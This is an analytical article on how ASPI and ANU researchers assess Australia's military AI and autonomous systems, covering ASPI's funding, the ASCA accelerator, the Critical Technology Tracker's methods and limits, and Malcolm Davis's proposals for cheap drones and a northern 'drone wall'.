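# ASPI and ANU assessments of Australia's defence AI and autonomous systems

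## The institutions and the defence programs they assess

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) is a Canberra think tank that the Australian government founded in 2001. The Australian National University (ANU), also in Canberra, houses the Strategic and Defence Studies Centre (SDSC), one of the country's oldest research centres on war and strategy. Researchers at both institutions publish assessments of how Australia develops, buys and governs military artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous systems, which are machines that, once started, carry out a task with little or no human direction. They write about the Department of Defence and the Australian Defence Force (ADF), which consists of the navy, army and air force. Australians call the two together "Defence". Defence also funds a good deal of the research about it.

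### ASPI and the ANU scholars

The government owns ASPI outright, and the Minister for Defence appoints its council, including one member nominated by the Leader of the Opposition. ASPI's *2024–25 Annual Report* (2025) sets out the three purposes in its charter: to give government an alternative source of advice on major questions of strategy and defence, to feed public debate, and to train specialists. The government pays for the alternative advice so that ministers can test what the department tells them. In June 2025 ASPI had 66 staff. Over the preceding year it published 34 reports and 995 short articles on its website, *The Strategist*. Its major reports deserve more weight than the articles because ASPI requires internal and external peer review for them, while the articles go through an editor.

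Three ASPI programs are relevant to military AI. Under ASPI's *2025-26 Corporate Plan* (2025), the Defence Strategy Program covers the defence budget, the ADF's operational needs and the development of its equipment. The Cyber, Technology and Security Program does data-driven work on critical technologies, cyber policy and foreign interference. ASPI's technology researchers also run the Critical Technology Tracker, which compares countries by their research papers. The AI and Security Program is newer and does not appear in the August 2025 corporate plan.

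Several bodies at ANU work on security, and outsiders tend to confuse them. SDSC dates from 1966 and is part of the Coral Bell School of Asia Pacific Affairs, which also has departments of international relations, Pacific affairs, and political and social change. A scholar at the school can therefore write about war without holding a post at SDSC. Toni Erskine, a professor of international politics at the school, led ANU's main project on AI and war, which studied how AI could affect a state's decision to use force. The National Security College, which the university and the federal government set up together in 2010, is a separate body that teaches officials and publishes its own policy papers.

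### Who pays, and what follows from it

ASPI took in A$14.3 million in the financial year to June 2025. Its annual report breaks the sum down as follows.

| Source | A$ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Defence, core grant for Canberra | 4.00 | 28.0% |
| Defence, grant for the Washington office | 2.50 | 17.5% |
| Federal agencies, project payments and sponsorship | 2.98 | 20.8% |
| Overseas governments | 1.44 | 10.0% |
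| Private sector | 1.11 | 7.8% |
| Civil society and universities | 0.67 | 4.7% |
| States and territories | 0.53 | 3.7% |
| Events | 0.49 | 3.4% |
| Defence industry | 0.40 | 2.8% |
| Interest, donations and currency gains | 0.20 | 1.4% |

The two Defence grants made up 45.5 percent of ASPI's income for the year, which is the figure ASPI quotes for Defence's core funding. That figure excludes five payments, totalling A$987,000, that Defence made for specific work such as workshops for air force personnel and a study of Australian responses to a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. ASPI counts these payments under federal agencies. With them, Defence supplied about 52 percent of the year's income.

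In its corporate plan, ASPI puts the share of its revenue from "non-government funding sources" at 55 percent. That figure is correct only if all revenue except Defence's core grants counts as non-government. By the table's categories, governments supplied about 80 percent in total.

Some of the smaller sums relate directly to defence AI and autonomous systems. The Office of National Intelligence, which coordinates Australia's intelligence agencies, paid A$164,800 for work on the Critical Technology Tracker. The arms makers Thales Australia and Northrop Grumman gave money, as did DroneShield, which sells counter-drone equipment.

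Defence also funded Erskine's project at ANU through a grant, but ANU and ASPI depend on Defence money in different ways. The university continues to employ its professors after a project grant ends, whereas Defence's core grant covers much of ASPI's running costs.

Defence has a say in what ASPI studies, because its core grant supports research on topics the two agree on, but none of this shows that Defence writes anyone's conclusions. ASPI says that it keeps its independence over judgements and recommendations, that having diverse funders protects this independence, and that it discloses who pays for what. The claim about diverse funders is the weakest of these, because so much of the money comes from governments. Disclosure is a better safeguard, since anyone can look up who paid for a given piece of work.

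ASPI authors have criticised both Defence's technology accelerator and its spending on autonomous systems, so the grant evidently does not prevent criticism. But complaints that Defence buys too few drones, too slowly, are still calls for a bigger or faster defence programme, which a defence department can accept. A report recommending that Defence forgo some class of weapon would be a harder test of independence.

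ASPI's funding arrangement is about to change. Peter Varghese, a former head of the foreign affairs department, reviewed federal funding for strategic policy work in 2024. He recommended that think tanks such as ASPI compete for grants from 2027, and that a Defence observer sit in on ASPI's council. The government also agreed to stop funding ASPI's Washington office. ASPI's core grant for Canberra rose to A$4.8 million for 2025–26, and its agreement with Defence ends on 30 June 2027. After that, ASPI will have no guaranteed grant to protect, but it will have to win money more often, quite possibly from Defence.

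### The strategy and its two-year cycle

Since 2024 the government has set defence policy in a National Defence Strategy (NDS), which it renews every two years. Each NDS comes with an Integrated Investment Program (IIP), a spending plan for the coming decade. The Australian Department of Defence's *2026 Integrated Investment Program* (2026) budgets A$887 billion for Defence to 2035–36. About A$425 billion of that goes to the equipment, bases and systems in the program, up from A$330 billion in the 2024 edition.

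Each revision also cancels, delays or changes projects, so an assessment of one edition can be out of date within two years. Think tanks time their advice to these revisions. ASPI's *Aligning for advantage* (2025), for instance, urges the ADF to update its documents on autonomous systems on the same schedule as the NDS and IIP.

The spending is based on a strategy of denial, which means deterring an attacker by making the attack look likely to fail rather than by threatening retaliation. Under this strategy, the ADF is to deter any adversary from projecting force against Australia through its northern approaches, the seas and islands between Australia and Asia.

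Autonomous systems appeal to Australian planners because a small force can field many of them and accept losing some. Wilson (2026) reports in *Drones, lasers, AI on wishlist for evolving battlefield* that Admiral Mark Hammond, the Chief of the Defence Force, supported this case by citing a Ukrainian attack in June 2025, in which 117 drones costing about $1,000 each did some $7 billion of damage to Russia's bomber fleet. The example only partly applies to Australia, because Ukraine launched those drones from trucks close to parked aircraft. A force defending Australia's north would have to find and hit moving targets across a great deal of ocean, which would take drones with more range and endurance, and these cost more.

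That may be why the two leading Australian systems are large. The MQ-28A Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed in Australia, is an uncrewed jet meant to fly with crewed fighters. Defence describes it as the first aircraft in 50 years to be designed, developed and built in Australia. Ghost Shark is an uncrewed submarine from Anduril Australia, the local arm of an American company. *Triple Helix* (2025) reports that the navy began the project in 2022, that 42 Australian firms joined the supply chain, and that the prototype arrived in 2024, a year early. The Parliament of Australia's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force* lists both among the systems that can survive in contested areas, and treats small, expendable machines used in large groups as a separate line of investment.

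Finding the total funding for autonomous systems takes some work, because the IIP's breakdown by priority includes it in the maritime, land and air programs instead of listing it separately. Undersea warfare takes the largest share, 23 percent, and most of that is for crewed nuclear-powered submarines.

Those submarines are the first pillar of AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Pillar 2 covers other advanced technologies: undersea warfare, hypersonic weapons, AI and autonomy, electronic warfare, quantum technologies and cyber. The three countries already run shared AI algorithms on data from their sonobuoys, the floating sensors that aircraft drop to listen for submarines, to help operators identify what they are hearing.

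### Autonomy, supervision and readiness

Budget papers often put "uncrewed" and "autonomous" systems under one heading, although the terms have different meanings. The Australian Department of Defence lists the MQ-4C Triton surveillance aircraft among its "autonomous and uncrewed systems" but describes it in the same entry as remotely piloted, so a person on the ground is in charge of the flight. Ghost Shark, an undersea vehicle, is a better example of autonomy. Radio and satellite navigation signals barely penetrate seawater, so nobody can steer it from moment to moment while it is submerged. It has to work out its position and continue its task alone.

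Autonomous systems also differ in the human role when a machine might use force. With a human in the loop, a person must approve the action before the machine takes it. AUKUS partners worked this way in 2025, when they put shared AI models into robotic systems for surveillance and simulated strike missions. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. The usual example is the Phalanx gun on many warships, which in automatic mode detects, tracks and fires at an incoming missile while an operator stands ready to stop it if something looks wrong. The operator may have only seconds to act, so "on the loop" can describe anything from real control to very little. In both cases, Defence commits to a legal review of every weapon before use, under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

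The technology readiness level (TRL) scale measures a technology's maturity, from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a system proven in use. A navigation sensor that works on a laboratory bench is at about TRL 4, and it reaches about TRL 7 once a prototype has guided a vehicle at sea under realistic conditions. The steps between those levels are expensive, and a lot of promising research stops there.

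### ASCA and the 2026 innovation strategy

Defence set up the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator (ASCA) to get technology across that gap. It opened on 1 July 2023 and replaced two schemes, the Defence Innovation Hub and the Next Generation Technologies Fund, which a government review that year had found no longer fit for purpose. EX2's *Defence to invest $3.4 billion in new defence accelerator* reported the budget as A$3.4 billion over ten years. Of this, A$591 million was new money, and the rest was innovation spending Defence had already planned.

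ASCA has three streams of work:

- **Missions** develop a specific piece of equipment for a need that Defence has set. They typically last three years, and ASCA's *Rapidly Transforming Innovations into Capabilities* describes performance targets and "off-ramps", points at which Defence can stop. Mission Talon Strike, for example, has paid the Australian company Innovaero A$20.8 million to certify and deliver a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it.
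- **Innovation incubation** takes ideas that firms can adapt and demonstrate quickly, often through competitions. In a 2025 challenge ASCA chose three companies, for contracts worth over A$6 million, to help underwater vehicles navigate without GPS.
- **Emerging and disruptive technologies** supports longer research with industry and universities, in fields such as quantum technology and information warfare. ASCA has put more than A$125 million into it, partly to find subjects for later missions.

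One current mission, Sea Spear, bears directly on the governance of autonomy because it is meant to certify the navy's autonomous vessels to "safely and lawfully" deploy what Defence calls effects, which include weapons.

By May 2026 ASCA had signed more than 130 contracts worth over A$409 million, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *2026 Defence Industry Development Strategy* (2026). The 2026 IIP allocates it between A$3.8 billion and A$4.3 billion over the decade, up to A$500 million more than the 2024 edition and about 1 percent of the whole program. Three senior officials, including the Chief Defence Scientist, initially guided ASCA. In 2025 it moved into the group of the Vice Chief of the Defence Force. Defence says the move was meant to tie ASCA's investments to operational needs.

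The newest policy document in this area is the Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy of 4 August 2026, a ten-year plan that updates one from 2024. The Australian Department of Defence's *Launch of the 2026 Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) lists six priorities: AI, autonomous systems, undersea warfare, quantum technology, high-energy lasers, and long-range weapons, including hypersonic ones. When the government announced ASCA in 2023, its list of priorities included "trusted autonomy" but had no separate entry for AI.

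The launch statement mentions Ghost Bat and Ghost Shark but not ASCA, which the companion documents cover. The IIP describes ASCA as a "critical pillar" of the innovation agenda. The industry strategy lists it as one of three routes from an idea to equipment, alongside the armed services' innovation offices and Defence's own scientists.

Information Age's *Australia unveils high-tech defence roadmap* (2026) highlights the roadmap's passages on AI. Defence wants to be ready to use AI in command and control and in targeting, and plans work on certifying AI software. It also intends to offer companies and universities low-cost opportunities to experiment in realistic military scenarios, and to invest in early-stage technologies that could reach operational testing quickly.

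Professor Tanya Monro, the Chief Defence Scientist, called the strategy "an evolution, not a revolution". At the Adelaide summit where the government launched it, she said success would mean technology passing into operational use (level 9 on the readiness scale), and that partnerships, prototypes and plans would not count (Australian Department of Defence, 2026).

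## Counting research papers: the Critical Technology Tracker

ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker ranks countries by how many influential research papers their scientists publish. It covers 74 technologies, including machine learning, advanced robotics and autonomous systems. ASPI uses it to argue that China's lead over Australia and its allies is growing. The US State Department, the Australian government and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American non-profit, paid for the first version, according to ASPI's *Funding & Team* (2026).

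### From a search query to a national share

ASPI took much of its original list of technologies to track, along with their definitions, from the Australian government's 2022 list of critical technologies, and has since added others. The definitions are broad. ASPI's *List of Technologies* (2025) defines autonomous systems operation technologies as self-governing machines that perform tasks with limited human input, and its examples include freight transport, industrial robots and uncrewed underwater vehicles. A well-cited paper on a warehouse robot can therefore count as much as one on a naval drone.

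For each technology, ASPI writes a search query for the Web of Science, a large database of journal articles and conference papers. The query has to find the relevant papers and exclude unrelated ones that use the same terms. Engineers call small satellites "microsatellites", for example, but geneticists use the same word for a repeating stretch of DNA. Defence scientists shared material in 2022 that helped ASPI write its queries. *ASPI's two-decade Critical Technology Tracker* (Wong Leung, Robin and Cave, 2024) explains that ASPI keeps the queries secret so that no country or institution can manipulate later rankings. That worry is reasonable, but without the queries outsiders can't repeat the count or check whether it includes the right papers. Since 2025 ASPI has also charged a subscription for the data, though the data for three technologies remains free to view.

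ASPI then takes the papers from the latest five years and classes the most cited 10 percent from each year as "high-impact." It ranks each year separately because older papers have had longer to collect citations. For 2003 to 2023, ASPI found about 103,000 high-impact papers in machine learning and 7,000 in autonomous systems operation, but only 398 in hypersonic detection and tracking, with no more than 42 in any year. A few productive laboratories could shift the national shares in a field that small.

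Each high-impact paper is worth one point. ASPI's *Methodology* divides that point equally among the paper's authors, then divides an author's share among their institutions if they have more than one. On a paper with five authors, each gets 0.2. If one of them has posts in both Sydney and Shanghai, Australia and China each get 0.1 for that author. This stops papers with dozens of authors from dominating the results. A country's share is its points divided by the world's total.

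As a check, ASPI also ranks countries by H-index, the largest number *h* for which a country has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. If the top two countries swap places between the two measures, ASPI considers which country leads too close to call.

### The monopoly-risk rating

ASPI also rates each technology for "technology monopoly risk", the risk that one country will come to dominate it. The rating is high if the leading country produces at least three times as much high-impact research as its nearest competitor and has at least eight of the world's top ten institutions in the field. It is medium if the country produces at least twice as much and has at least five of the ten. Otherwise it is low.

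Suppose Country A has 36 percent of the high-impact papers on some technology and Country B is second with 10 percent. A has 3.6 times B's output, a large enough lead for a high rating. But if only six of the top ten institutions are in A, the technology rates medium. With four it would rate low, however large A's lead in papers. In 2024, advanced radiofrequency communication rated medium because China had 3.3 times the output of the second country but only six of the top ten institutions.

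"Monopoly" is a strong word for what the rule measures. In 2024 ASPI gave drones, swarming and collaborative robots a high rating when China had 38.4 percent of the high-impact papers and other countries had more than 60 percent. The rule compares the leading country only with the second, so a rating can change if ASPI counts the European Union as one country. It can also change with how ASPI defines an institution. In 2024 ASPI split the University of California into its campuses, but it still counts the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which has about 113 institutes, as one institution.

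### Results from 2023 to 2026

ASPI's *Our Reports* dates the launch to March 2023 and lists the updates since. The main results are as follows.

| Edition | Papers from | Technologies | China first | High monopoly risk | Australia in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2018–2022 | 44 | 37 | 8 | 9 |
| August 2024 | 2019–2023 | 64 | 57 | 24 | 7 |
| December 2025 | 2020–2024 | 74 | 66 | 33 | 7 |
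| March 2026 | 2021–2025 | 74 | 69 | 41 | 8 |

At its launch, *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (Gaida, Wong-Leung and colleagues, 2023) found that China led in all but seven technologies, and that the United States led in those seven. China's leads in advanced robotics and autonomous systems operation were narrow enough that the tracker rated the risk of a Chinese monopoly as low in both.

In June 2023 ASPI identified 23 technologies it considered relevant to AUKUS Pillar 2, the partnership's work on advanced technology. ASPI's *AUKUS relevant technologies* (2023) ranks China first in 19 and the United States first in four. The United States, Britain and Australia come first in eight when their papers are counted together. The table below compares their combined share with China's, and adds China's share from the following year's edition.

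| Technology | China, 2018–22 | AUKUS pooled, 2018–22 | China, 2019–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous systems operation | 26.2% | 29.6% | 34.3% |
| Advanced robotics | 27.9% | 33.0% | 34.5% |
| Adversarial AI (attacks on AI systems and defences against them) | 30.9% | 33.7% | 31.1% |
| Machine learning | 33.2% | 24.5% | 36.5% |
| Drones, swarming and collaborative robots | 36.1% | 16.9% | 38.4% |
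| Autonomous underwater vehicles | 56.9% | 14.3% | 66.8% |

Pooling the three countries' shares changes the result where China's lead is small. It can't for underwater vehicles, because China has more than half of the world's high-impact papers and all of the top ten institutions. The pooled share is also only a sum, so it would be the same if the three countries' laboratories did no work together. The Strategist's *AUKUS* (2023) therefore treats it as an argument for closer collaboration, and suggests bringing in Canada, Japan and India.

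By August 2024 the partners had lost their combined lead in robotics and autonomous systems, and were about level with China in adversarial AI. This shift was suspiciously fast, because the two editions share four of their five years of papers, 2019 to 2022. China's share in autonomous systems rose by eight points, which would require its share in 2023 to be 40 points higher than in 2018 if the number of papers were the same each year. ASPI revised its search terms between the editions, which probably explains part of the jump. Changes between editions are therefore weaker evidence than the ranking within any one edition.

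The long-run trend is much harder to attribute to search terms. Wong Leung and colleagues extended the data back to 2003 and found that the United States led 60 of the 64 technologies in 2003–2007, while China led three. American institutions produced over 80 percent of high-impact drone papers in 2003 and 10 percent in 2023. The early figure comes from a tiny field, with only 13 such papers in its smallest year, but China also overtook the United States in far larger fields.

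The December 2025 update added ten technologies. The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* (2025) lists four of them, including generative AI and computer vision, as having a high monopoly risk. ASPI also found that the United States employs the largest share of the researchers who write the most cited papers, which seems inconsistent with the update's other results. One possible reason is that ASPI can trace careers only for researchers with a public profile in ORCID, an international register of researchers.

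ASPI published its latest results on 31 March 2026. According to The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker*, China took the lead from the United States in natural language processing, genetic engineering, and nuclear medicine and radiotherapy. The number of AI technologies at high risk of a Chinese monopoly doubled to four with the addition of machine learning and advanced data analytics. Advanced robotics and autonomous systems operation both moved from medium to high risk. The article singles out these two because, combined with strong AI, they offer "great military advantage".

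Australia was in the top five countries in eight technologies. It had entered the top five in geoengineering, returned to it in electric batteries and dropped out of it in hydrogen and ammonia for power. Only three Australian universities were in the top ten for any technology: Tasmania in geoengineering, Melbourne in neuroprosthetics and New South Wales in protective cyber security. Cyber security is the only one of those three fields that has much to do with defence, and New South Wales had fallen from first in it in June 2023 to fifth.

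### What ASPI recommends

Gaida and colleagues made 23 recommendations in 2023, which ASPI still stands by. They want allied governments to consider sovereign wealth funds, at 0.5 to 0.7 percent of national income, to pay for venture capital, research and the growth of new firms, with a sizable part set aside for high-risk projects. They also propose technology visas and research grants between allies. They recommend that Japan and the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) build a joint intelligence centre to analyse Chinese technology, starting with public sources.

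The 2026 update backs Australia's negotiations to join Horizon Europe, the European Union's research fund, which has a budget of €93.5 billion for 2021–27. Australia could pool its money with Europe's and take part in research it is too small to do alone. The tracker's data supports joining fairly well, since Australia has few leading institutions and most of the strong ones outside China are in other countries. Membership would help with early research but not with turning it into equipment, which is ASCA's job.

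### Objections to counting citations

The most common complaint about the tracker is that scientists tend to cite colleagues and compatriots, which favours countries with many scientists. Zhang (2023), an innovation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, argued soon after the launch that counting self-citations gives large organisations an advantage. Zhang added that other methods, such as tracing which papers researchers cite together, put the United States well ahead in many fields. In *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies*, the journalist Xiaoying You (2025) reported a similar objection from Wang Yanbo of the University of Hong Kong. Wang also suspected that the choice of technologies affects the results, because China has concentrated on new fields and is weaker in established ones such as semiconductor chips.

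ASPI concedes much of this. Gaida and colleagues acknowledged that citing compatriots raises the scores of countries that publish a lot, though they said that citing one's own work can be legitimate. Wong Leung and colleagues replied that they chose the Web of Science for its strict selection of journals and deliberately left out separate Chinese and Russian citation databases. This keeps out weak journals, but Chinese authors can still cite each other in good ones. A count that excluded citations from the author's own country would show how much of China's lead depends on domestic citations.

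Language probably doesn't inflate China's figures. English accounts for 99.97 percent of the high-impact papers, which if anything favours English-speaking countries.

The other main objection is that the tracker can't include unpublished research, whether classified or kept private by companies, and in defence technology there may be a lot of both. Wong Leung and colleagues raise the possibility that American research moved into classified programs earlier than China's, which would make the United States look weaker than it is. They answer that China is likely to do the same, so other countries shouldn't take comfort from it. That is a sensible warning, but nobody can tell from it how large the error is, or even be sure of its direction.

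The gap for company research is easier to see. Huawei, one of the world's biggest makers of mobile network equipment, was the top Chinese company in advanced radiofrequency communication in 2024 but ranked only 58th among institutions. It's more likely that Huawei doesn't publish most of its important research than that it does little.

### From papers to military power

Even a perfect count of good papers would not show what they lead to. ASPI says the tracker measures the intensity of a country's research and indicates its future technological level, but does not measure what the country can do now.

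Gaida and colleagues support the link with figures on patents. Patents cite 80 percent of papers in the top 0.01 percent by citations, 60 percent of those in the top 0.1 percent and 40 percent of those in the top 1 percent. The proportion falls quickly as the group widens, and the tracker uses the top 10 percent because the top 1 percent would have left too few papers in some fields. The patent and the paper may also come from different countries, since anyone can read a published paper.

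In ASPI's own examples, a research lead sometimes comes with a lead in products and sometimes doesn't. China leads research on drones and also makes 90 percent of the commercial drones used in the United States. Its research lead is even larger in advanced aircraft engines, where it had 63 percent of high-impact papers and all ten top institutions in the 2024 edition. Yet David Lin of the Special Competitive Studies Project, who helped review that edition, told Xiaoying You that Chinese engines still don't match the best American and European ones for performance, reliability or durability. Wong Leung and colleagues explain that China sometimes publishes heavily because it is ahead and sometimes because it is trying to catch up. This is plausible, but a defence planner can't tell from a high score alone which of the two is happening.

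The delay between research and results can be very long. China passed the United States in high-impact engine research in 2011, but American applicants still filed more patents each year until 2019. Taiwan shows a similar lag. It makes about 90 percent of the world's advanced chips, yet in 2024 it ranked only seventh for recent chip research, down from second in 2008–2010. ASPI can reasonably treat current papers as a sign of future industrial strength, but it doesn't give a typical delay, so it is hard to say when a forecast has failed.

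Gaida and colleagues argue that if the tracker had existed two years earlier, China's nuclear-capable hypersonic missile would have surprised American intelligence less in August 2021, because China was producing nearly half of the high-impact research on advanced aircraft engines. They make this argument in hindsight, and the category also covers ordinary jet engines. The tracker ranks China first in 69 of 74 technologies, so it would have given similar warnings about almost every other technology.

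Australia is a small counterexample. Its research ranking in autonomous underwater vehicles had slipped significantly by 2024, the year the navy received its first Ghost Shark. The Web of Science would not include Anduril's unpublished engineering or the navy's orders. For a country that buys much of its technology from allies, research rank may be a poor guide to what its forces can field.

ASPI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* describes plans to add patents to the tracker, which would bring it one step closer to tracking products. In June 2027, ASPI will add the papers published in 2026.

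### Natural language processing as a test case

In natural language processing, the branch of AI that includes chatbots, papers can be compared directly with products. China was not among the top five countries for this research in 2003–2007. It drew level with the United States in yearly output by 2021, trailed by less than one percentage point over 2019–2023, and took the lead in the tracker's 2026 edition. In generative AI, which the tracker counts separately, China already had a high monopoly rating in December 2025.

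The strongest public language models of late 2026 nonetheless come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best Chinese models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind. In 2024, Wong Leung and colleagues had already cited GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, as evidence of American strength.

A country can lead the paper count, and even earn a high monopoly rating, without having the best products. One likely reason is computing power, which paper counts don't measure. Wong Leung and colleagues wrote in 2024 that American export controls on advanced chips were slowing China's progress in several areas of AI. Another is that companies build the leading models and have commercial reasons not to publish their methods.

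ASPI could reply that China took the lead in papers only recently and that its models may overtake the American ones in a few years, which is quite possible because the gap between them is small. The high rating for generative AI would then have been a correct forecast, but it would still have been wrong about the present, and a government choosing AI for its armed forces in 2026 needs to know about both.

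## Reading budgets and programs: ASPI on autonomous forces and ASCA

ASPI's defence analysts work from strategies, spending plans and contracts, which show what the ADF has ordered and what the government has only promised. Their main study of autonomy is *Aligning for advantage*, which senior analyst Malcolm Davis published in December 2025. Davis thinks Australia is developing good advanced uncrewed machines but has too few cheap ones to go with them.

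### The case for cheap systems in large numbers

A strategy of denial may require the ADF to fight a long war against a major power, and Davis judges that it has too few fighters, warships, submarines and ground vehicles to do so. Buying many more crewed platforms would cost too much, and the ADF would struggle to find the crews. Davis therefore proposes a "high–low mix", with Ghost Bat and Ghost Shark at the high end and large numbers of low-cost machines at the low end. The danger is that Defence will repeat its habit of buying a few complex platforms, this time uncrewed.

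The shortage is hard to dispute, but Davis gives no price, range or quantity for the low end. The smallest machines can't cover Australian distances; the "first-person view" drones the army tested in a 2025 exercise have a range of 20 kilometres. Richard Marles, the Defence Minister, confirmed in the Department of Defence's *Radio Interview, ABC AM* (2026) that Australia specialises in larger drones because of distance.

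Some cheaper systems do have the endurance. Open Forum's *Send in the drones* (2026), by the journalist Michelle Grattan, reports that the government is spending A$176 million on 40 more Bluebottles, uncrewed boats for surveillance and hunting submarines. That is about A$4.4 million each, and the purchase will bring the navy's Bluebottle fleet to 55. Australia can therefore already buy low-cost surveillance systems, but Davis doesn't show that it can buy low-cost systems for long-range strikes.

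The report makes six recommendations:

1. Defence should design, test and deploy a high–low mix quickly, for all three services.
2. It should replace its ageing guidance. The ADF's joint concept for autonomous systems and the navy's strategy both date from 2020, the army's strategy dates from 2022, and the air force has none of its own. Davis wants a single joint concept, revised every two years.
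3. Defence and industry should build an "ecosystem" that keeps updating machines after delivery, within days or weeks for hardware and hours for software. Machines would have short service lives, which would avoid decades of maintenance costs.
4. AUKUS Pillar 2 should concentrate on autonomous systems, strike, and air and missile defence.
5. Defence should invest more in stopping drones, mainly through electronic warfare and directed-energy weapons such as lasers.
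6. The ADF should be ambitious in how it uses autonomous systems. Davis's example is a "drone wall" across the north.

### The drone wall and human supervision

The wall would cover the air and sea approaches in layers. Ghost Bats would fly furthest forward to find and attack enemy aircraft, missiles and drones. A larger number of cheaper drones carrying sensors and missiles would fly behind them, followed by crewed F-35A and F/A-18F fighters. Ground-based air defences would protect vital sites. Uncrewed boats and submarines would support the aircraft, and commercial satellites in low orbit would connect the whole force.

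This order is odd for a plan built on large numbers of cheap machines, because the scarce ones meet the enemy first. When Davis wrote, the air force was testing eight early Ghost Bats and expecting three of an improved model. Davis doesn't estimate how many the wall would need or what it would cost, so nobody can yet check the claim that it would be much cheaper than adding crewed aircraft. The plan is still useful as a first sketch of how the machines might work together, since Defence could test it in simulations and exercises.

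An enemy would try to jam the satellite links. A drone that loses its link has to break off or carry on unsupervised, and Davis doesn't say which it should do. Davis calls the focus on Australia's legal and ethical obligations unavoidable, but argues that this focus, along with general caution about new technology, slows large-scale acquisition. Davis sees the challenge as speeding up while still meeting those obligations.

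The evidence that law causes much of the delay is thin. Davis names no project that a legal review held up, and most of the delay the report describes comes from procurement habits and Defence's culture. Some of the proposals would also make supervision harder. Davis would allow humans to be "starting the loop", which means ordering a machine to act, as well as on the loop. Starting the loop is a weaker safeguard if the person can't intervene afterwards. Defence has also promised a legal review of every weapon before use, so with software updates within hours, it would have to decide which updates change a weapon enough to need a new review.

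### The cost of shooting down a drone

Davis concludes that directed-energy weapons are the most cost-effective defence against drones, citing figures from Andreas Schwer, the chief executive of EOS Australia, which sells laser weapons. Schwer puts the cost of shooting down a drone at $500,000 to $1 million with a missile, $15,000 to $25,000 with a rocket, about $150 with a cannon round and $1 with a laser, but does not specify the currency.

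These figures count only what each shot uses up. That is a large part of the cost of using a missile but almost none of the cost of using a laser, where the money goes on the weapon, its power supply and its crew. A laser that cost $10 million to buy and run over its lifetime would cost about $1,000 per drone destroyed if it destroyed 10,000 drones, but about $100,000 per drone, more than the rocket, if it destroyed 100. The cannon figure is also misleading, because a gun may need many rounds to hit a small drone.

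Pat Conroy, the Minister for Defence Industry, made a fairer comparison in the Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Melbourne* (2026). He said that countries have been firing $3 million missiles at $100,000 drones, whereas Australia's planned interceptors will cost tens of thousands of dollars. One of them, the Corvo Strike, is a drone with a warhead, so its price covers the whole weapon but not the radar that finds the target.

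Davis is still right on the basic point that a defender who relies on expensive missiles against cheap drones will probably run out of missiles first. But whether a shot is worth its price also depends on what the drone would otherwise destroy. A $3 million missile is well worth firing if the drone is about to hit a radar that costs far more.

### Three criticisms of ASCA

In August 2023, seven weeks after ASCA opened, The Strategist's *Accelerating defence innovation into ADF service* (2023) argued that Australia's problem was adopting inventions rather than producing them. It cited ASCA's predecessors, the Defence Innovation Hub and its sister scheme, which in seven years had failed to get their projects into ADF service, even though the Hub had put more than A$240 million into over 150 contracts. Ukraine was using cardboard drones from the Melbourne company SYPAQ that the ADF did not stock.

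The article blamed grants that poorly matched the needs of major projects, rules that kept serving personnel out of discussions, and slow purchasing. In one case, Defence's acquisition group took 587 days to deliver a safety beacon that any boating shop sells. The article proposed that managers of major projects agree in advance to invite a tender from the inventor if the invention worked. It called grants without such an agreement "innovation theatre".

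Through Mission Syracuse, ASCA is paying for two counter-drone weapons. The Department of Defence's *Albanese Government to invest up to $7 billion in counter drone defence* (2026) lists contracts of A$21.3 million with AIM Defence for a laser and A$10.4 million with SYPAQ for Corvo Strike. Conroy said the plan was then to fund them into service through LAND 156, a larger counter-drone project with its own budget. But Major General Hugh Meggitt, the head of ASCA, said at the same press conference that ASCA would only offer the weapons to LAND 156, which would decide whether to buy them. That is a much better route into service than the Hub's inventors had, but it is less than the advance agreement The Strategist wanted.

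Davis instead criticises ASCA for preferring mature technology, funding small numbers of prototypes and leaving them to traditional procurement. Davis wants it to accept more risk and learn from Brave1, a Ukrainian government program that gives developers money, expertise and the chance to test their products in combat. Ukrainian units choose drones and other equipment from Brave1's online marketplace, and Ukraine has tried to shorten development to a few months or even weeks.

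Australia could copy the Brave1 marketplace, but it would lack the wartime conditions that make it work. Ukrainian units find out within days whether a drone works well, and they need the next one immediately. An Australian unit would have to rely on exercises to choose. Brave1 is also weak evidence for backing immature technology, because a unit ordering from a marketplace wants something that already works. It is better evidence for letting users choose and buying quickly. By comparison, ASCA approached industry for Mission Syracuse in mid-2025, drawing interest from 140 companies, and the contracts followed about nine months later, in April 2026.

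*Indo-Pacific contest demands an Australian Silicon Valley*, published in The Strategist in June 2025, seems to make the opposite complaint. It objected that ASCA was too focused on distant programs, citing only "recent commentary" as evidence. It urged support for existing products, such as secure communications networks and rugged computers.

The two criticisms can both be true, because a mature technology can still take years to reach soldiers if Defence buys it slowly. Both pieces object to slow delivery, but they disagree about how to spend any additional money. Davis would spend more of it on early ideas that might fail, while the June article favours finished products.

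The Department of Defence's *Integrated Investment Program* (2026) gives enough detail on ASCA's projects to check both.

| ASCA work | Value, A$ million | Timescale |
|---|---|---|
| Mission Black Thorn (defeating enemy air and missile defences) | over 61.5 | 12-month contracts |
| Mission Syracuse (counter-drone) | over 45 | typically up to three years |
| Mission Talon Strike (loitering munition) | 20.8 | typically up to three years |
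| Three innovation challenges | about 20 | demonstrations in 2026 |
| Emerging and disruptive technologies | over 125 | long-term research |

Long-term research accounts for nearly half of the money in the table and about 30 percent of the more than A$400 million in ASCA contracts, a large share for an organisation said to neglect immature technology. But more than half of the money in the table is for work with a short deadline, which doesn't fit the claim that ASCA is preoccupied with distant programs. The June article may have been more accurate when it appeared, since ASCA signed the Black Thorn and Talon Strike contracts in 2025 and the Syracuse contracts in 2026.

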